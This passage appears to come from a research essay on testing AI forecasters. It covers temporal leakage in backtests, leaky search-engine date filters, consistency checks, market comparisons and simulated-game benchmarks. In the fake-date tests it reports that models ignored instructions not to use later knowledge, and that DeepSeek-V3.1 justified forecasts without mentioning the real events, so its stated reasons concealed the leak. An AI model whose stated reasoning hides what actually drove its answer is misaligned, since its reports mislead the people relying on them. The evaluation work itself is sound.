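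### Choosing what to check

Random selection prevents the checker from favouring easy claims. Somebody has to list every claim and then let a program choose which to check. If a tester can make 300 checks, one claim from each of 300 forecasts is better than 30 from each of ten, because connected errors within a forecast then matter much less. The forecasts could come from Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public collection that contains rationales from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Readers can filter it by horizon, so a tester could sample long-range forecasts separately.

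A random sample will contain many claims that hardly affect the forecast. The tester can instead weight each claim by its influence on the forecast probability, for example with the Shapley values that Zhang and colleagues use for leaked information, and draw claims at random in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats. If a checker that catches 80% of errors finds none in 300 such draws, the bound of 1.25% applies to the share of the total weight carried by false claims. This matters more to someone using the forecast than the share of claims that are false.

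## Can questions about past events test a forecaster?

Only outcomes can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good. Checking premises cannot, and outcomes take time. A backtest avoids the wait. The tester picks a date in the past, gives the forecaster only what people could have known then, and scores its answers against what happened. Startups use backtests to improve their AI forecasters. Hindustan Times points out that they can wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions and run the same questions again, which is impossible with a human forecaster.

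A backtest is fair only if no information from after the chosen date reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples where such information did get through, which is called temporal leakage. It can come from the model's training data, its search results, or the choice of questions.

### Models that remember the outcome

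The obvious precaution is to use only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, but a published cutoff may not cover all the training data. Developers publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it did not identify a meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. This may have been a guess, since a November visit was already under discussion in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing a buffer of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

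That leaves few questions for a new model. Economists in particular often use older events and tell the model to ignore everything it learned about later ones. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* recommends against testing forecasters this way, because the instruction does not remove the knowledge.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, offer a simple way to test whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore what it knows from after a given date. They give it the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation for some past quarter and ask for a forecast one year ahead. Then they give it the same figures but say that it is February 2030. In both prompts, they tell the model not to use any knowledge from after a date three years before the real quarter. A model that obeyed would have only the figures and general economics to work with, so the two sets of forecasts should look alike.

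Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 were tested on 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models failed on interest rates, growth and inflation, most visibly around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. The models usually read these as the start of a recession when given the real date, but when the date was changed to 2030 they put more emphasis on inflation and forecast higher values for all three variables. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its 2008 forecasts without mentioning any real event, so its explanations alone would not have revealed the failure.

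A second test moves the knowledge limit up to the real date, so the model may use everything it knows about 2008 up to November. A difference from the 2030 forecasts can then come from leaked outcomes or from this permitted background. The background alone can make a backtest overstate future accuracy, because a model forecasting next year will have no such detailed memory of the months before. All three models failed this test too. In one case, Qwen3 explained an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

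Neither test measures how much accuracy a model gains from knowledge it isn't supposed to use. A model might also react to the year 2030 for unrelated reasons. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, depended partly on the month in the prompt, although a large difference remained when Eliseev and Seleznev matched the months. Passing would not rule out a leak either, since the same leak could affect both forecasts.

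### Searches that return later pages

Most backtests of forecasters with web search have relied on the search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filters work on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They set the filter to the day each question opened and retrieved about 100 pages per question. A model then judged whether each page contained information from after that day.

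| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggests the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that states the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The judge agreed exactly with human labels on 76.1% of a sample of pages, so the percentages are approximate. El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information got through:

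- A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023.
- A 2016 article carried a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave its last update as 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

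They then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model, forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page stating the answer. With only the leak-free pages, about 74 per question, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as without search (0.244). With the five or so pages that leaked most, it was 0.108. On these questions, almost all the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks.

Removing pages with later information does not solve the whole problem, because later events also affect how the search engine ranks older pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. The first result had a wrong date. The second was an article about how the Electoral College works, and they attribute its high ranking to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Congress normally counts the electoral votes on that date, so a search engine in 2019 might also have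 found the article, but it probably would not have ranked it so high. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Such results would show a forecaster which subjects were about to become important, even if every page was old.

Deleting updated pages can also make a forecaster look better than it was, because the original version of a page may have pointed to the wrong outcome, and a forecaster working at the time would have read it.

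### Questions that give the answer away

Backtests often contain questions whose answers a forecaster can infer from the fact that they have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. The data for the 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues covered questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. They included one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

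A forecaster can use the same logic to work out that an answer is no. If it knows that it is 2025 and that a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 has already resolved, it can infer that she didn't, because she would not have reached that age until 2026. Testers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.

Questions written after the event can also give away their answers, because news reports mostly describe things that happened. One dataset asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such clues.

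### Measuring leakage and adjusting the score

Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can suggest leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, although they couldn't have memorized any of the outcomes. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about events close to its cutoff, and becomes outdated for later ones.

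Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, and they offer two ways to separate them using outside information. One is to look for a sudden rise in error at the cutoff, which suggests leakage because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized outcomes stop abruptly. This method detects only leakage close to the cutoff.

The other compares the model with a control whose forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. The estimated inflation of the score, B, is

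B = (model's error after the cutoff − before) − (control's error after − before)

and the adjusted Brier score is the measured score plus B. Suppose a model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.17 on later ones, while the control scores 0.18 and 0.20. Then B = 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, and the model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.15. The calculation assumes that both models' legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate for one model rose to 0.055, but a better-matched control showed no significant leakage.

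Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. If a forecast made without the memory would be 30% and the event happened, the squared-error loss is 0.49. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, cuts the loss to 0.12. That is three-quarters of the reduction that full knowledge would give. The memory may not appear in the rationale, so the claim-level measure that Zhang and colleagues use could miss it.

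To validate the methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one open model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy that saw the outcomes had no advantage on questions without documents, but its advantage grew as the outcomes were repeated, reaching 0.063 on questions with 64 documents. The estimators detected the leak in this copy at the right date and detected none in the other.

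Among commercial models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with models from other developers. GPT-5.5 did show a significant jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) when compared with forecasts that older models in its family had made in real time, but this estimate is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie treat it as a sign of leakage around the cutoff and do not use it to correct GPT-5.5's whole score.

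The negative results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the comparison across developers, the test could reliably detect only leaks of 0.05 to 0.11 or more. Rival forecasters often differ by 0.01 or less, so a leak too small to detect could easily change their ranking.

### The dispute over superhuman forecasting

In 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed that a fairly simple system built on GPT-4o made forecasts at a superhuman level. Its Brier score in a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions was 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd.

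FutureSearch disputed this and similar claims in September 2024. It argued that later information had contaminated the data, and that the system beat the crowd only after a statistical recalibration that the crowd's forecasts did not receive. Before recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's score. Halawi reported that the result did not replicate on a different set of questions. In another paper, by Hsieh and colleagues, FutureSearch found a sample forecast whose base rate and simulation were hallucinated because the search had returned no relevant data. FutureSearch acknowledged a conflict of interest, since simple prompts that beat human forecasters would make much of its work obsolete.

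In May 2026, Metaculus made a similar criticism of claims that AI had matched superforecasters. It thought the developers of AIA Forecaster had done the best job, with a score of 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. But it was not convinced that they had ruled out leakage or chance, and professionals had won every live comparison Metaculus had published by then.

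AI has since done much better in live contests. It appears to have reached parity on ForecastBench, nearly tied with Metaculus's professionals and won the Metaculus Cup. These results don't show that the claims made in 2024 were right, because those claims were about much weaker models. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares the recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head competitions.

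Live tests keep the outcome from leaking, but a forecaster can still copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench supplies the market price with some questions, so a forecaster can match the market by repeating the price. Dominus (2026) compared the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices they had received. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving forecasters the crowd's probability openly and scoring only how far they improve on it.

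Trading profits measure this improvement directly. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on $100,000 invested in Kalshi, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These gains cannot come from leaked outcomes, but spectacular results get more attention than failures, and a few months of trading can be profitable by luck.

### Fair comparisons with a frozen archive

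Backtests are still worth running despite these problems. A tester can avoid the worst of them by choosing questions from after the models' cutoffs and giving the models an archive collected before the outcomes were known. *FutureSim* (2026) does this with 7.36 million news articles and 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. Its developers chose an offline archive after they found faults in the date filters of search services. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps live search but adds other defences, including a model that looks for leaks and a block on the websites that settle the questions.

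*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines the two approaches in a test called FABench. The test has 287 questions to be answered as of 1 July 2026, such as whether UK growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The archive holds about 20 million news pages captured before that date, and its ranking uses only statistics from those pages, so later events can't raise a page's rank. For pages from the live web, a model that sees neither the question nor the answer judges whether the text was public by the cutoff date. When agents searched only the web, this model withheld 16% of the pages.

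All eight models that Wang and colleagues tested forecast better with retrieval than without it. This was true even when they could search only the archive, so leaked web pages cannot explain the whole gain. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the five best systems scored 57 to 58. Models that read more pages tended to gain more from retrieval.

A backtest can also show where forecasts go wrong, because the tester has the agent's research as well as the outcome. Wang and colleagues found that some agents gave more weight to unofficial reports than to newer official statements, and others applied correct evidence to the wrong case. A developer can fix such a fault and run the same questions again the next day.

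Leakage matters less for comparisons than for absolute scores, since a leak that helps two systems equally doesn't change their order. But one system may benefit more than another. For example, a system that reads 50 pages per question has more chances to find a leaked answer than one that reads two. FABench isn't entirely free of leakage either, because its developers could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions. A backtest is therefore most useful for choosing between versions of a system, and the chosen version still needs a live test.

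### How many questions a comparison needs

To compare two forecasters, a tester subtracts one's squared error from the other's on each question and averages the differences. The number of independent questions needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

where δ is the true difference in Brier score and σ is the standard deviation of the differences on single questions. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1,

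n = (2.8 × 0.1/0.01)² = 28² = 784

or about 780 questions. A σ of 0.1 is what we would see if one forecaster said 45% and the other 55% on every question, since each outcome would then favour one of them by 0.1. If σ were 0.2, the test would need four times as many questions, or about 3,100.

The same formula, with σ = 0.1, gives the smallest difference that some of these tests would usually have detected:

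| Comparison | Questions | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| FABench: agents and market prices | 54 | 0.038 |
| AIA Forecaster's live test against market prices | 64 | 0.035 |
| The 2024 superhuman claim | 177 | 0.021 |
| FABench: agents with each other | 287 | 0.017 |

The claim of superhuman forecasting was based on a lead of 0.0018. Confirming a lead that small would take about 24,000 questions, so the result would have been inconclusive even without leakage.

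Questions are rarely independent, so even more are needed. If they come in groups of 20 that depend on the same events, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number required rises from 784 to about 2,270. Paleka and colleagues describe an extreme case, a set of questions about American politics in 2025, asked before the 2024 election. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain has roughly an even chance of beating every honest rival. If many systems enter, the winner may simply have made the right bet. Backtests that start from several different dates reduce this risk, and running them is much quicker than waiting for as many live contests.

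### From months to decades

The forecast about colds covers 14 years. A clean backtest with the same horizon would need a model with no information from after 2012. Researchers have trained models only on text up to a given year, but according to Eliseev and Seleznev these models are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones. A current model can be tested cleanly only on events from the months since its cutoff. The UK growth question in FABench resolved after six weeks.

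Even with a suitable model, few independent tests would be possible. Only three non-overlapping 14-year periods fit into the years since 1984, and all the questions from one period share the same recessions, wars and pandemics.

Questions about short periods also make it hard to detect errors that matter over decades. Suppose an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster knows this while another believes the chance is 1%. Over three months, they would forecast about 0.125% and 0.25%, and a tester would need about 25,000 independent questions of this kind to tell them apart by Brier score. Over 14 years, they would forecast 7% and 13%, a difference that could change a donor's decision.

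This example assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is unlikely for colds. The chance that colds halve is close to zero until an effective product is on sale, and then depends on how many people use it. Two forecasters could agree on every question about the next three months and still disagree completely about 2040.

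## How can a forecast be judged before its outcome is known?

The 7% forecast for colds has barely been tested, because its question stays open until 2040 and clean backtests of current models cover only a few months. Even the outcome cannot refute a single 7% forecast. Donors have to decide whether to rely on it long before 2040. They can check whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, compare them with other forecasts, watch for earlier events that bear on the outcome, and find out how well anyone has forecast over such long periods. All of these provide weaker evidence than a long run of outcomes.

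### Why early results mislead

Scoring only the long-range forecasts that resolve early can make a good forecaster look worse than a bad one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 20% chance of happening by 2040, and that this is exactly right. If the events are about equally likely in every year, around 6 will have happened by 2030. As with the question about alien life, every question that has resolved by then will have resolved yes. On these questions the forecaster's Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, while a rival who said 60% for everything gets a better score of 0.16. By 2040, when 20 of the 100 events have happened, the forecaster's score over all the questions is 0.16 and the rival's is 0.32.

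A fair score in 2030 has to include the 94 questions that are still open, which is only possible if the forecaster also gave probabilities for 2030. A forecaster who gave each event a 6% chance of happening by then would score about 0.056. Long-range forecasts should therefore come with probabilities for several dates, although a good score in 2030 would not show that the probabilities for 2040 are right.

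### Testing whether the probabilities fit together

A tester can find some errors today by asking the forecaster related questions. For any event A,

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

If a system gives a 7% chance that colds will halve and, when asked separately, an 85% chance that they won't, at least one of the numbers is wrong. A reader can see this without knowing anything about colds.

Another rule covers two events:

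P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a broad antiviral nasal spray will be on sale in the United States by 2035, and a 50% chance that, if it is, a tenth of adults will use one regularly by 2040. The chance of both should then be 30% × 50% = 15%, but the forecaster says 25%.

One way to measure the size of this error is to ask how much money someone could make from it. Suppose the forecaster has to buy and sell tickets that pay $1, at prices equal to its own probabilities. A bettor could make three trades, with these results in cents:

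| Trade | A and B happen | Only A happens | A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on "A and B" for 25 | −75 | +25 | +25 |
| Buy a ticket on "B if A" for 50, refunded if A does not happen | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Buy half a ticket on A for 15 | +35 | +35 | −15 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The bettor gains 10 cents whatever happens, the difference between 0.25 and 0.15. If the three probabilities had been consistent, no combination of trades could have guaranteed a profit.

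Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use such profits to put different kinds of inconsistency on one scale. In their version the prices move as the bettor trades, which limits the gain, and the score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. If a forecaster gives A the probability p and "not A" the probability q, the score is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

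If two probabilities should total 100%, a forecast of 50% and 60% scores about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss the total by ten points, but they score 0.057 because the same gap counts for more near 0% or 100%. A small tolerance is sensible, since a difference between 48% in one run and 50% in the next is not a serious inconsistency.

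The forecast about the nasal spray would score about 0.016 and fail. The same calculation produces consistent replacements of about 34% for A, 58% for B given A, and 20% for both. It changes all three because the arithmetic can't show which was wrong.

Probabilities for different dates can also conflict, for example if a forecast gives an event a lower probability of happening by 2040 than by 2035. If a risk f stays the same every year, the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*). A risk of 1% a year therefore comes to 63.4% over a century, not the 100% you get by adding up the yearly risks or the 1% you get by averaging them.

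### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested this on 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o combined the questions into sets whose answers should satisfy one of ten rules. Forecasters built on eight models then answered each question separately, usually for 5,000 sets in all.

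The table shows how strongly the inconsistency scores for some of the rules correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain: the same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And: P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
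| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase: the same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rules about conditional probabilities did best. The chain rule is also the most relevant to the forecast about colds, whose rationale lists four requirements that must all be met. A tester could ask the system for the probability of each requirement given the earlier ones, multiply them and compare the result with the forecast's 7%.

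The other correlations are less convincing. For negation, the correlation changes sign between the two sets of questions. Part of the pattern may also reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for inconsistency across all ten rules. A second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations, correlated more strongly (0.85 and 0.66). With only eight models, all from 2024, it is hard to know how much consistency adds beyond general ability.

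The questions also resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues suggest that the relationship will hold over longer periods, and they have published 3,000 checks on 900 questions that run to 2028. Developers can use these checks now. When the questions resolve, researchers can see whether the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, ran the 2028 checks on a model with 8 billion parameters before and after training it to forecast. The training used about 52,000 questions written from news articles and rewarded both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. The trained model, OpenForecaster, was more accurate and better calibrated on events from May to August 2025. Its consistency changed as follows (lower scores are better):

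| Rule | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence: P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Chain | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives the overall improvement as 44%, which does not match the 15% in its detailed results. Consistency on negation became much worse. A forecaster would score 0.063 by giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 74%. Scores on the conditional and chain rules, which had tracked accuracy best in the earlier study, changed fairly little even though the forecasts improved. Consistency may therefore be better for comparing very different models than for measuring the progress of one.

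Forcing a forecaster to be consistent doesn't seem to help much either. Paleka and colleagues repeatedly adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the profit a trader could make from violations of a given consistency rule. The forecasts then obeyed that rule better, but they did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent with other rules. Training a model to pass the checks could also make them useless as a test.

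The basic objection to consistency checks is that a consistent forecaster can still be wrong throughout. Suppose a system relies on an invented trial in which a nasal spray prevented most colds. It might raise its probabilities that the spray will be approved, that many people will use it and that colds will fall by half. If those probabilities fit together, consistency checks will miss the false premise. A forecaster that always says 50% also passes the negation and paraphrase checks, though it fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

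A failed check is more informative than a passed one because it proves that at least one probability is wrong, whereas probabilities that pass could still all be wrong.

### Market prices and expert medians

Comparing a forecast with a market price or the median forecast of a group of experts at least brings in information from outside the forecaster. For its open questions, the recall study measured how far each model's forecasts were from the Polymarket price.

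If forecasts are judged by their distance from the market price, no forecaster can score better than the market. Suppose the true chance is 7% and the market price implies 15%. A forecaster who says 20% then scores better than one who says 7%. This is a practical problem because AuditForecast has already beaten Polymarket's prices, and this measure would have counted some of its improvements as errors.

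Prices are also less reliable for distant events, because traders have to tie up their money for years. Suppose the market price implies a 15% chance that colds will halve by 2040, and a trader is sure that the true chance is 7%. A bet against the event costs 85 cents and returns 93 cents on average, a gain of about 0.6% a year over 14 years. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, the trader would probably do better with a savings account, so the price may stay wrong. Many questions also have no market. Alexander complains that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that their resolution criteria are prone to gaming.

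Experts do not have to tie up money, but they may all have read the same papers. An AI forecaster with web search may also have read the experts' estimates, and if so, its agreement with them shows little. The three similar forecasts for colds support one another only to the extent that they rest on different evidence. A reader could check this by comparing their premises.

### Earlier events that bear on the outcome

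Some evidence about colds will arrive well before 2040, such as the results of Intercept's first Phase 2 trials, due around 2030. To make use of these results, a forecaster should state today how likely the trials are to succeed and what each result would imply. The probabilities have to satisfy

P(H) = P(S) × P(H given S) + P(not S) × P(H given not S)

where H is that colds halve by 2040 and S is that at least one of the trials succeeds. For example, a forecaster might give S a 40% chance, and H a 15% chance after a success and about 1.7% after a failure. These combine to 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.017 ≈ 7%. In 2030 a tester can score the 40%, and readers will know in advance whether to move to 15% or to 1.7%.

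The trials are a useful indicator because 15% and 1.7% are far apart. If they were 8% and 6.3%, they would also average 7%, but the trials' result would hardly matter. A forecaster who wants a good record has an incentive to choose indicators that are easy to predict, so someone else should choose them.

Even a well-chosen indicator tests only part of the forecast. A system could predict trial results very well and still misjudge how many people would use a spray every day against a mild illness. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes proxies for long-run outcomes in its field as "elusive".

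The method also depends on conditional forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on these about a year before his November 2026 article and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters at conditional forecasting.

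### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Mantic Monday 11/15* explains reciprocal scoring, a way for a tournament to score forecasts when no outcome is available. Several teams work separately, and each scores well if it predicts the others' answers. A team that expects the others to aim for accuracy does best by working out the most accurate answer.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to think carefully. But an experiment that needs outcomes can't show how well the method works on questions that stay open for decades.

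Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from reporting something that only they know. Suppose one forecaster discovers that a trial everyone else relies on never took place. She lowers her own estimate from 15% to 7% but expects the others to stay at 15%, so she can expect to score best by reporting 15%. If the organisers let forecasters share evidence before they answer, she can correct the others, but the answers are then less independent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would use reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores, for judgments such as which explanations are insightful and which short-term questions would be most informative about the long term. They also consider the possibility that any gains will be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

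Another way to judge a forecast before its outcome is known is to ask a model whether it looks reasonable. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models charts of past data followed by a forecast. The researchers had spoiled half the forecasts, for example with a wrong trend or a false spike. The best model had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a human expert. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. On real sales data, the forecasts that the model flagged had errors at least 10% larger than those it passed.

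The sales forecasts covered 28 days, and over a period that short the future usually resembles the past. In another test, with artificial data, the models did worst when a forecast left out a rise in sales that an upcoming promotion should have caused. Models might be even less useful as critics of a forecast about 2040, which depends on whether somebody breaks a long historical pattern.

### Simulated worlds

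A tester can avoid a long wait for outcomes by asking for forecasts about a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilizations build cities, discover technologies and fight wars. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts its state 30 to 210 turns later. The computer then plays the rest of the game, so the tester can score the forecasts immediately.

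A simulated world has two other advantages. A tester can load a saved game, change one thing (Lee and colleagues changed a civilization's government or gave it 500 gold) and play on to score forecasts about the effects of a decision. A tester could also replay the same game many times with different random numbers, as Lee and colleagues propose, to estimate how likely an event was, which a single real-world outcome can't show. If the event happened in 70 of 1,000 replays, the right probability would be close to 7%.

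Forecasts were less accurate for more distant turns, as expected. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so the errors don't seem to come from misreading the reports.

Skill at Freeciv may not carry over to the real world. Among 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in the game and scores on real questions from ForecastBench was 0.43. Game scores correlated about as strongly with a general index of AI ability (0.48), so the game may mainly measure general ability. Lee and colleagues point out that the game is simplified and that its players follow fixed rules, whereas human opponents adapt. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, cautions that its results do not validate policy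 recommendations for human societies.

### Why more capable models did worse

In May 2026 researchers used the same game, under the name FBSim, to test forecasts of quantities. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for five percentiles of, for example, the gold in a civilization's treasury. They scored the answers with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

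CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be z or less, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalizes a forecast for being far from the outcome as well as for being on the wrong side of a threshold.

At 30 turns, more capable models did better (a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy). At 210 turns they did worse, with a correlation of −0.42 and a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The problem was in the upper percentiles. More capable models were better at detecting that a quantity was growing, and they raised their 90th percentile to allow for much more growth. When a war or some other shock ended the growth, their 90th percentile was far above the outcome. The 10th percentiles differed much less.

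Yes-or-no questions can completely hide a 90th percentile that is far too high. Suppose two models both give an 80% chance that a civilization will have more than 261 gold at turn 240. One puts its 90th percentile at 2,000 gold and the other at 20,000, and the outcome is 300. Both get a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. When the outcome falls below the 90th percentile, the standard penalty is a tenth of the distance between them, which is 170 for the first model and 1,970 for the second. On the yes-or-no questions in FBSim, more capable models did better (+0.45).

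To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the growth. More capable models again did worse (−0.62), but they did better (+0.61) when the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar fall. The combination of accelerating growth and a sudden reversal seems to mislead them.

Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen these cases because the growth ended. Such a sample makes any forecast that gives serious weight to continued growth look worse than it should. Their measles data avoid much of this problem because they include every usable season in American states from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 series. In these data, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. They found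 no reversal for influenza, whose outbreaks grew less explosively.

Telling a model what the numbers represented helped in some cases. On COVID-19, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39 once the prompt named the country and the start date. On hyperinflation, the correlation didn't change, even though the models identified the crises in 46 of 48 direct questions. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and gave a median about seven million times too high.

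Claude Opus 4.6 was the newest model in the study, so the results may not hold for current models. The models also had no web search, and they used minimal reasoning in the tests on real data. The study is still a strong reason to ask long-range forecasters for a range of outcomes as well as the probability of crossing a single threshold. This applies more to epidemics or prices than to the common cold, where nobody expects explosive growth.

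### How well people have forecast decades ahead

Long-range forecasts with precise probabilities and known outcomes are rare. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked specialists and generalists for the probabilities of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 they could score all the forecasts. The questions were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would see their borders change. The researchers chose these slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

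Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. On borders, they had no advantage (0.097 compared with 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear weapons. The scores are low partly because the events were rare. Always answering 0% to the nuclear questions would have scored only 0.12 over 25 years. But the nuclear specialists clearly beat forecasts based on the true frequency of the events, which nobody could have known at the time, and both groups beat such forecasts on borders.

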